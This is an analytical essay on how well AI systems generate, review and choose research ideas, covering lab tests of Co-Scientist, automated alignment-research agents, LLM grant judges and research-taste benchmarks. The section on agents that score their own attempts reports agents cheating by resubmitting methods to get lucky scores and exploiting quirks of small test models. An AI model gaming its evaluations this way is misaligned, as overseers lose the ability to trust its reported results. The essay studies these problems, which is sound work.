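Laboratories have tested some of the medical hypotheses generated by Google's Co-Scientist. Gottweis and colleagues showed oncologists its 30 top-ranked drug candidates for acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and the oncologists chose five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukemia cells. All three already had some evidence in their favor. But one of them, binimetinib, had done little by itself in a trial with patients whose leukemia had resisted treatment or come back. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients.

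The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. In one line of leukemia cells, 10 nanomolar halved the cells' viability, compared with 180 nanomolar for noncancerous cells, so a dose between the two might kill the cancer and spare healthy tissue. But two of the other three leukemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough for them would harm the noncancerous cells first. The team also tested seven drug combinations. In one line, the drugs mostly worked better together than separately, but results in another line were mixed.

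Four of the eight single drugs succeeded, but the team didn't test drugs that oncologists had chosen without Co-Scientist, so there is no baseline for judging that rate. The oncologists also filtered the candidates before testing, so some of the credit may belong to them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests a fair reading, which is that Co-Scientist proposed drugs and some were active against specific cell lines under expert guidance. That goes beyond a hypothesis but is still far from a treatment, as Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge, because success in a dish doesn't guarantee that a drug will work in patients.

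*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system's ideas with a scientist's. The team asked the system, Co-Scientist, which proteins that control gene activity might drive liver fibrosis, the buildup of scar tissue in the liver. It named three, and one of the scientists chose two others from the literature. The team then gave drugs that block each protein to tiny lab-grown livers. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells, while neither of the scientist's choices worked.

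This is weak evidence of better judgment because there were only five targets. If the AI and the scientist had chosen equally well, both successes would still have been among the AI's three targets 30% of the time. The scientist could also choose only targets that Co-Scientist hadn't named. One of the successful drugs, the cancer drug vorinostat, had already reduced liver scarring in rodents, so Co-Scientist may have been good at finding a neglected lead in the literature, which is useful but a different skill from coming up with a new idea. Several members of the team worked for Google.

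In the third case, microbiologists had already worked out by experiment how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria, but hadn't yet published the answer. They gave Co-Scientist the question and some background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses tails from a variety of viruses to get into new hosts. Comparing a hypothesis with an unpublished result avoids the expense of a new experiment, and the system couldn't simply have looked up the finished paper. But this is one success on a question that the microbiologists already knew had a good answer, and choosing that question was much of the work.

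### Agents that can score their own attempts

The strongest results come from AI research, where agents can run an experiment, see the score and try again. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), in small open models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. Agents could read each other's results before their next attempt, and they continued for up to 48 hours.

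For each behavior, three to five public tests measured how much a method helped:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test, which rewards progress on all of them. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified, and the agents never saw the test questions.

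For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviors. They had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The AI methods also beat the untrained models on a hidden test for all ten behaviors, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

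Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers submitted one version of an idea and never saw a score, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts, a few of which probably scored well by luck. The size of the agents' advantage also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap, against an average of 20% for six researchers' ideas, but the best AI method was only 20% better than the best human one. The agents' lower cost is harder to dispute, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

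Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents would have done better with expert guidance. They started 30 new runs from one human idea each and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read the same published research, so this shows only that one expert's idea added little to what was already in the literature.

The winning methods were rarely original. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an LLM judge rated as novel. In simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. A panel that scored these methods for novelty would have learned little about which ones worked.

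Success on a small test problem doesn't always carry over to production training. In an earlier project, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Two researchers had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance normally lost by training with a weak teacher. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%, for about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on math tasks and 47% on coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. The agents had probably exploited quirks of the small models they worked on.

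A reliable score doesn't guarantee steady progress either. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that automatically carries out a model's ideas for training language models and measures how well they work. The models often proposed sensible changes, but the search tended to stall early. Training a model on the results raised the average quality of its ideas but didn't improve the best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas.

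### Where the score is a matter of judgment

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that beat the safety researchers, did badly that same summer on a different kind of task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents worked on the questions that two unpublished conference papers had tackled. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving them a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

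The agents handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those hypotheses after small tests on handmade or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same faults.

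The test covered only two questions. The graders may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they themselves had already answered the same questions their own way. Their verdicts were so negative that bias is unlikely to explain them fully. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

They also supplied the questions, which may be the harder part. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI and human economics papers and found that the AI papers trailed by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution.

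### Why cheap attempts matter

AI systems' results vary a great deal from one attempt to the next. On one task in *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of real AI research problems, the best of three runs scored 80.4, while the average was about 31. Someone who has to choose a run without being able to score them can therefore expect about 31, not 80.4.

Suppose that each of an AI system's ideas has a 2% chance of being excellent. The chance of finding at least one excellent idea in n attempts is

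1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

With 150 attempts, this comes to 95%. If each attempt takes half an hour, as the training runs did in Chen and colleagues' study, 150 attempts take 75 hours of computing. If each takes 103 hours, as the projects did for Si and colleagues' recruits, they would take more than seven years of full-time work. In the second case, someone has to pick a few ideas from the written plans, as a grant panel does.

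The calculation also assumes that the score is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks without a clear measure of success, AI research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. More attempts wouldn't help on such tasks, and might make things worse by adding to the number of convincing mistakes to choose from. Even on tasks with clear scores, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a better result by chance.

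The laboratory studies fall in between. A team can afford to test several drugs on cells, but a trial in patients takes years, and nobody can run 150 of them.

### How well did the scores on paper predict the results?

Si and colleagues' 2025 study checks this directly, because the same ideas were scored before and after they were carried out. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores.

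| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Of the four scores, effectiveness is the most direct forecast, because reviewers predicted how well the method would work and other reviewers later judged how well it had. For human ideas, the average forecast was almost exactly right (4.83 against 4.78), but the forecasts did not help identify which ideas would succeed. The forecasts for AI ideas did not either, and their average was nearly two points too high.

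Both sets of scores are noisy, so the correlations would be well below 1 even if the ideas' quality hadn't changed. With 24 AI ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. The scores may have had some predictive value, as grant scores do for human projects, but the study found no sign of it.

Nobody scored feasibility a second time, so the accuracy of the original scores is harder to judge. The recruits' experience suggests that the AI ideas were less feasible than the human ones. Six of the 43 projects had plans that called for human judges who proved too expensive, and all six were AI ideas. That would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The reviewers' feasibility scores had barely reflected the problem.

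A plan can also be feasible and achieve nothing. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that an automated system carried out more than 90% of Claude's ideas for one training problem, but Si and colleagues (2026) note that language models' ideas often look plausible and turn out to be ineffective. Such a plan could pass NIH's two scored factors, because neither directly addresses whether the idea will turn out to be right. Heilmeier's question about why an approach will succeed does address this, but reviewers overrated the AI ideas most on that question.

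## Can language models review proposals as people do?

Si and colleagues paid $25 for a half-hour review. At that rate, having four people review each of 1,000 AI-written plans would cost $100,000 and take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Reviewers are also hard to find. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that researchers turn down nine in ten of UKRI's review requests.

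Developers of idea-writing systems tend to use LLM judges, both to pick the best ideas along the way and to test the finished ones. Sternlicht and colleagues note that each new system typically comes with its own judge, which the developers have rarely tested. On real grant applications, LLM judges agree with human reviewers a little less than the reviewers agree with one another, and they do much worse at judging novelty.

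### Scoring real applications

Funders keep applications confidential, so few researchers have tested LLM judges on them. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, obtained 2,267 applications to four UK calls from 2023, two in economic and social research and two in engineering and physical sciences. UKRI kept the applications on a secure server with no internet connection, so the team could use only open models that would run there. They tried six models, all small by current standards (1 to 32 billion parameters), and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 performed best.

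Thelwall and colleagues had only the sections of each application that described its vision and approach. They gave Gemma those sections and UKRI's criteria, asked it ten times, in slightly different words, for a score from 1 to 6, and averaged the answers. Gemma's scores were too high and too close together to use directly. In one funding call, they had a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the reviewers' scores. The team therefore compared only how Gemma and the reviewers ranked the applications, and the table gives the correlations.

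| Who scored the applications | Gemma and the group's average | Gemma and one person | Two people in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panel members, before their meeting | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma's 0.26 looks slightly better than the 0.24 between two reviewers, but an average is less noisy and so easier to match. If r is the reliability of one review and R is the reliability of the average, another human reviewer should correlate with that average at

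√(r × R)

If one reviewer's score has a reliability (r) of 0.24, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability (R) of 0.49. A fourth reviewer's scores would then correlate with that average at about 0.34, and even a perfect judge of merit would reach only 0.70. Gemma did a little worse than a fourth human reviewer would. It would pick the application the reviewers preferred in 57–61% of pairs.

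The gap is wider for panel members, though the comparison is unfair to Gemma. The panel members had seen the outside reviewers' scores and comments, which probably brought their own scores closer together. They also scored only the applications that survived the first stage, and good applications are harder to tell apart. Unlike Gemma, the reviewers could also read about the team and the costs.

Sandström and Thelwall tested six open models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. On average, the models' scores correlated at 0.22 with the reviewers' average. Gemma did best, at 0.33, when it had only the title and summary. With the full text, it reached 0.24. Two panels had scored the same 26 applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

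Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns rather than evaluating the proposals. They are probably right, but human reviewers may also do this to some extent. In the Dutch early-career competition, panelists who read only a paragraph about each project ranked the applicants much as the others did.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial by a funder that gets more than 70 short applications a year. Generalist reviewers normally cut these to a shortlist of about 15, which specialists then review. The lab built a group of AI agents to research each application, then ranked the applications through more than 1,000 comparisons in which an agent chose the stronger of two. The ranking took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the generalists.

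On more than 200 applications from earlier years, the agents were as good as the generalists at identifying the ones the lab had funded. The test favored the generalists, since the lab could fund only applications they had shortlisted. It may also have favored the agents, because their background research could have turned up signs of which applications had been funded. The lab doesn't report how often either group was right, so the result is encouraging but hard to assess.

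The lab also showed the agents' reports to its decision makers during a live round, after its usual review and before it settled the shortlist. The reports included points that the reviewers had missed and helped the lab choose better specialists for the next stage. The lab still has people review every application.

### Can a model spot planted faults?

A model can match reviewers' rankings without identifying what is wrong with a proposal. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* by damaging six real proposals from a university computer science department in 42 ways. They removed key staff, inflated budgets, stretched timetables beyond the funder's limit and deleted explanations of acronyms. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, reviewed each version. Three other models checked whether its review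 had criticized the fault, and their verdicts closely matched a person's on a sample of 50.

GPT-OSS-20B caught about 21% of the faults. It did best, at 41%, when the team had edited the call for applications so that the proposal no longer fitted it. The model may have detected departures from the usual wording of such calls. It caught only 6% of the faults in clarity, a kind of problem that human reviewers often raise, and never detected an altered acronym. Thorne and colleagues suggest that language models don't report gaps in a text because they learn to fill them.

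The model caught 29% of the faults when it reviewed a proposal section by section, compared with 17% when it read the whole proposal at once. A version in which five simulated experts wrote reviews and ranked one another's also caught 17%, and its scores were unreliable. Differences between the proposals accounted for only 11% of the variation in those scores, and most of the rest came from running the same review again. In the section-by-section version, differences between the proposals accounted for 50%.

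Experienced UK grant reviewers judged most of the model's comments valid. But many of them concerned compliance, such as data protection and environmental sustainability, which reviewers don't usually think worth raising with a panel. Human reviewers did not assess the damaged proposals, so we don't know how many of the 42 faults a busy reviewer would have missed.

### Judging novelty

To test judgments of novelty, researchers need ideas whose novelty they already know. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) takes its ideas from papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference whose reviews are public. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR reviewers scored each paper's novelty. Schopf and Färber kept papers whose scores differed by no more than one point, and averaged the scores into a label from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly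 novel). A language model then reduced each paper to its problem, aim and approach. The resulting dataset, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas. Schopf and Färber tested seven models on 277 of them, and also gave each model summaries of about 25 related papers.

They scored the models by macro F1. For each of the five labels, F1 combines the share of ideas with that label that the model identified and the share of its guesses at that label that were right. Macro F1 is the average over the labels, and a perfect score is 100. GPT-5 scored highest, at 17.2, but picking labels at random would be expected to score about 18.5 on the same ideas. GPT-5's labels were off by 0.93 points on average, while always answering 3 would have given an average error of 0.86.

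No model identified any of the 15 ideas that the reviewers considered not novel. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4. Yet GPT-5's explanations included about 90% of the reviewers' points about what already existed and 86% of their points about what was new. A judge's sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that its score is right.

The reviewers had read complete papers with results, while the models saw only a summary of the idea, so some disagreement is unavoidable. But that doesn't explain why the models so rarely called an idea unoriginal. Failing to flag unoriginal ideas is the error that matters most to funders, because AI-written ideas sometimes copy earlier work.

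*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares AI and human research questions. For its benchmark, RQ-Bench, which has no novelty labels, language models identified the questions that 746 well-cited computer science papers address, and people confirmed a sample of 50. Six AI models then read the earlier studies behind each paper and wrote five questions of their own. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the best of the five against the human question.

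For 50 papers, two human experts made the same comparison without knowing which question came from GPT-5.5. They judged which was less obvious.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the human question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Taking the best of five favors the AI model when the judge is noisy, since one of the five is likely to get a lucky score. The human questions had an advantage too, because they came from successful papers. But neither advantage explains why people and LLM judges reached opposite conclusions about the same pairs. The experts thought GPT-5.5's questions sounded like they addressed a gap in the literature but were often narrow and tied too closely to one earlier paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini how closely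 each question depended on a single source, it rated GPT-5.5's questions as much narrower than the human ones. So LLM judges may do better when asked about something specific than when asked about novelty in general.

### How the wording changes the verdict

In an October 2026 study, Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether LLM judges give the same verdict when the instructions change. They took their novelty labels from the text of ICLR 2026 reviews. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its scores were in the top tenth for its area, and as less novel if the opposite held. The team also assumed that ideas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single attempt were less novel than the top papers. The computer science professor supported this assumption in all 30 pairs.

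Six OpenAI and Anthropic models compared pairs of ideas. In one prompt, the team told them that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. In another, the team only asked which idea was novel. Without the information about reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 points to below 50%, and it changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Even if the reviewers' labels were wrong, at least one of the two opposite verdicts on each of those pairs must be incorrect.

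Some judges did well under some conditions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a macro F1 of 89 when it classified single ideas as coming from top conference papers or written by AI. But these were the easiest cases, with a wide gap between the two groups. Changes that helped one judge also often hurt another.

Giving the judges related papers made little difference on average and sometimes made their judgments worse. One judge had rated an idea combining two concepts as novel, as reviewers had. After it was given one paper about each concept, it rejected the idea as a combination of existing parts. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model with unlimited web search, cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6, which was given only five abstracts, and scored 11 points lower.

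These judges are most useful to developers for deciding which of two systems has better ideas, but their instability is a serious problem for such comparisons. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the instructions reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and changed the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A developer's choice of prompt could therefore make a new system look much better, even by accident.

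### Judging soundness

Soundness should be easier to judge than novelty, because a model can look for faults such as missing comparisons without knowing the whole literature. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench* on 1,099 machine learning proposals. They used a language model to extract the hypothesis and planned experiments, but not the results, from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. They labelled each proposal using the reviewers' soundness scores, and left out papers whose reviewers did not agree closely or gave middling scores. This left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

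Those reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Going by the published percentages, the researchers' verdicts matched the reviewers' labels about 80% of the time.

With ordinary instructions, 12 models approved an average of 74% of the unsound proposals. Telling them to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong cut this to 19.9%, but it also cut the share of sound proposals they recognized from 92% to 36%. With this stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Under ordinary instructions, the models still approved 65% of the unsound proposals among the 327 that the researchers had judged, so the reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't explain the models' leniency.

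The models noticed gross errors but missed subtler problems. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 60 of them unsound, and uses an LLM judge with these average error rates.

| Instructions | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
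|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 of 60 | 3 of 40 | More than 80% |
| Strict | 48 of 60 | 26 of 40 | 65% |

Random rejections would be correct 60% of the time, so a rejection under strict instructions is almost no evidence that a proposal is unsound. Under ordinary instructions, a rejection is a useful warning, but an approval is weak evidence that a proposal is sound, because 44 of the 81 proposals that pass are unsound.

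### CRANE

In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a UKRI-supported cybersecurity research network, had used an AI tool to screen funding applications. The tool rejected half of them before anyone had read them. Academics objected, and UKRI was criticised as well. Ten days later CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

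CRANE reversed its decision because of the backlash, so the reversal doesn't show that the tool's ranking was poor. But any judge would struggle to reject half the applications without losing good ones, and the size of the cut matters much more than whether a person or a model makes it. Suppose that a tool's ranking correlates with the reviewers' average at 0.26, as Gemma's did, and that the scores follow bell curves. A funder that rejects the half ranked lowest by the tool will lose about 32% of the applications that reviewers would have put in their top tenth. With a single human reviewer, whose correlation is 0.34, it would lose about 27%. If it uses the tool to reject only the lowest tenth, it will lose about 4%.

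The Spanish foundation la Caixa uses AI more cautiously. Sandström and Thelwall explain that the foundation's language models pick out the weakest-looking applications, and two human experts briefly check each one. The foundation rejects an application without full review only if the models and both experts consider it weak. This has saved only a small number of reviews. But if a good proposal confuses the models, either expert can still send it to full review, and people remain responsible for every rejection.

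### Where an LLM judge could help

The evidence supports using LLM judges to flag weak proposals, as long as people check the flagged proposals before any are rejected. It also gives some support to using a model as an additional reviewer. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one of the reviewers at the first stage. The table uses their correlations to estimate the effect of this change, showing how closely the combined score would match a proposal's merit if the model's score counted as much as a person's.

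| Readers | Correlation with merit |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.62 |
| Two people and Gemma | 0.66 |
| Three people | 0.70 |
| Three people and Gemma | 0.72 |
| Four people | 0.75 |

Gemma adds about half as much as another person would, at almost no cost, but replacing one of three people with Gemma makes the score slightly worse. Adding more models would help less than adding more people. In the Swedish study, the models' ratings agreed more with one another (0.34) than with the reviewers' (0.22), so the models probably share some mistakes that averaging can't remove.

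LLM scores could also break ties between applications, as Sandström and Thelwall propose. A lottery may be better, because applicants can't learn to write for it. Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start writing for the AI instead of for experts, and that research could suffer if models have too much influence over what gets funded. A model trained on older text might fail to respond to a new virus or protect a small field, which a human panel can do.

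The case for using LLM judges to compare AI-written plans with human ones is much weaker. In both RQ-Bench and Liu and colleagues' physics study, LLM judges favored AI-written work over human work, while people did not. Developers also shouldn't rely on LLM judges' novelty scores to show that one system has better ideas than another, unless the result holds up under several sets of instructions and in a sample of human reviews.

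Newer models may be suited to a larger role in review. All the models in these tests of grants, novelty and soundness are older than GPT-6 Astra, which agreed well with experts in *InsightPro*. But that test covered only AI-written ideas, so it doesn't show whether the model would score human proposals fairly. To find out, researchers could mix human and AI proposals, fix the instructions in advance, and have enough people score the same set to measure how well the reviewers agree.

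## Can AI models choose good research directions?

Scoring proposals is only part of a program manager's job, which begins with deciding which questions to fund. That decision requires research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the outcome is known. Researchers have built at least six tests of research taste in AI models since 2025. Models do no better than chance on some of them, while the best model beats human experts on one.

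Much of the difference comes from how each test defines a good choice. Suppose a model recommends that a laboratory study gut bacteria before genes or dosage. The laboratory could ask several psychiatrists whether they agree, but they may share a prejudice. It could wait a year and see whether other laboratories take up gut bacteria, though a field may follow a fashion. It could wait longer and count citations, but citations accumulate slowly and favor famous laboratories. Or it could run a small version of each study and see which one finds something, which works only for questions that can be answered quickly.

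### Agreement with experts

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which small teams spend four months on a safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted each proposal, such as why defenses that do well in tests fail against new attacks. Baig and colleagues discarded the weak questions and added some of their own, leaving 45. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals, which AI graders and an AI agent narrowed to three with some human feedback. The final set had 135 proposals of 200–250 words each.

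Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the two researchers in the other pair, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

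| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, talking to one colleague did not raise researchers' agreement with people outside the conversation. The same was true of the mock NIH panels. Agreement rose only among researchers who were strongly confident afterward, and the 68% for that group comes from just 65 comparisons, so the true figure could be between about 57% and 79%.

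The team also used recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one person didn't know of earlier work. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, a kind of disagreement that funders' written criteria are supposed to reduce.

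For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final 92 pairs cover 50 proposals. To estimate how well people would do, the team drew scores for the two proposals from researchers in the other discussion pairs. These scores favored the same proposal as the original researcher in 77% of the 85 pairs where they weren't tied. In the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

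One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 right answers and another supplied 27. Other researchers' scores mostly support those answers, but the benchmark reflects the views of a small group from two safety organizations. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark can't show which ones would have worked.

### Why the models scored near chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, at 41%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the strongest models available for other work.

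With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Even Fable 5's lead could be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would be expected to score about 60%. Real models make similar choices, which would lower that figure somewhat. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence of real ability.

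One problem is that the models are sensitive to the order of the two proposals. Swapping them changed a model's stated probability that a given proposal was better by up to 25 percentage points. For example, a model might give a proposal a 60% chance when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. Baig and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders, but the models that were most sensitive to order still tended to score worse.

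The models also paid too much attention to the question behind the proposals. Both the researchers and the models were told to judge the ideas, not how well they answered the question. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, the models' stated reasons were based on that question 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same run, it got only about four of the 18 right.

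A few proposals also account for much of the gap between models and people. Four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs that don't include them, human agreement was 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to eight. The proposals had already passed through several rounds of selection by AI graders, which may have removed the weaknesses that models notice most easily and left the ones they miss.

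Another fair objection is that neither the people nor the models had enough time. For every 15 proposals, researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or ten minutes per proposal, while Si and colleagues' reviewers spent half an hour on each idea. The models had to answer from the text they were given, without discussion. Researchers' agreement before discussion was close to chance, so one researcher working alone might have scored little better than the models. The result therefore shows only that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs. Letting several models debate each pair of proposals would be a fairer comparison.

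### Agreement with authors about the next step

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) used directions that authors had already recommended in their papers, instead of asking new experts. It drew on 19 machine learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. For each paper, a model read the research goal and main results, then chose between two next steps, one suggested by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. The models saw each of the 80 pairs in both orders.

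The eight models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45.0–67.5% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. They chose the other direction both times for 15.0–36.2%, and changed their answer with the order for 12.5–28.7%. When models chose the other direction both times, they often did so on the same pairs, and the direction they chose was often to test the method at a larger scale or in more settings. Most of these disagreements remained when Trehan and Chopra instead told the models to predict what the authors would choose.

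Ten people tried 23 of the pairs, each in one order only, and picked the authors' direction 61% of the time. With each order counted separately, the models picked it between about 54% and 76% of the time, so some probably did better than the people. The comparison is rough, because the people could skip pairs and the models couldn't.

This test may measure recognition more than taste. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' suggestion was closer in wording to the rest of the paper, so a program that always picked the closer option would score 80%, better than any of the models. A direction that authors list as future work may be their best idea, but it may also be an experiment they didn't have time for or a weakness they expected reviewers to raise.

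According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic ran a similar comparison on real research sessions. Judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step to the researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. These figures deserve caution because they are second-hand and Anthropic was evaluating its own models.

### Agreement with what a field did next

*IdeaTaste* compared AI proposals with the work of whole research communities. It collected papers available by the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, such as code generation and automated research, with between 30,264 and 94,674 papers per area. AI agents searched these collections and wrote proposals, usually in groups of 300, and six models produced more than 90,000 proposals in total. *IdeaTaste* then compared them with the 1,136 to 5,188 papers that people published in each area between January and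 August 2026.

The first comparison covers what each side read. For any proposal and human paper, the overlap is

J = papers that both cite / papers that at least one of them cites

If a paper cites 40 works from the collection, a proposal cites 20 and they share ten, J is 10/50, or 0.2. The team found the closest human paper to each proposal and averaged the overlaps, which gives P. Then they found the closest proposal to each human paper and averaged again, which gives R. The score for citation matching is

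2PR / (P + R)

Using both averages prevents a group of proposals from scoring well by crowding around one popular paper. If P is 0.30 but R is only 0.05, the score is 0.09.

The second comparison covers ideas. A language model summarized every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. An LLM judge compared each human paper with the five most similar proposals, one heading at a time. A match on a heading counts for more if such matches are rare:

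weight = −log₂ p

where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that heading. In research on world models (AI systems that predict how an environment will change), about 25% of human papers share a problem with another paper, so a match on the problem has a weight of 2. Only 6% share a research plan, so a match there has a weight of 4. A proposal that shared a paper's problem and motivation but not its approach or plan would earn about a third of the credit for those four headings.

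Human papers scored only 10.5–13.9% on ideas when the team compared them with one another, because two groups seldom make the same plan. The team therefore reports AI results as a share of the human score. The agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. In machine learning systems, where human papers scored 13.6% on ideas, 18% of the human level would be a score of about 2.4%.

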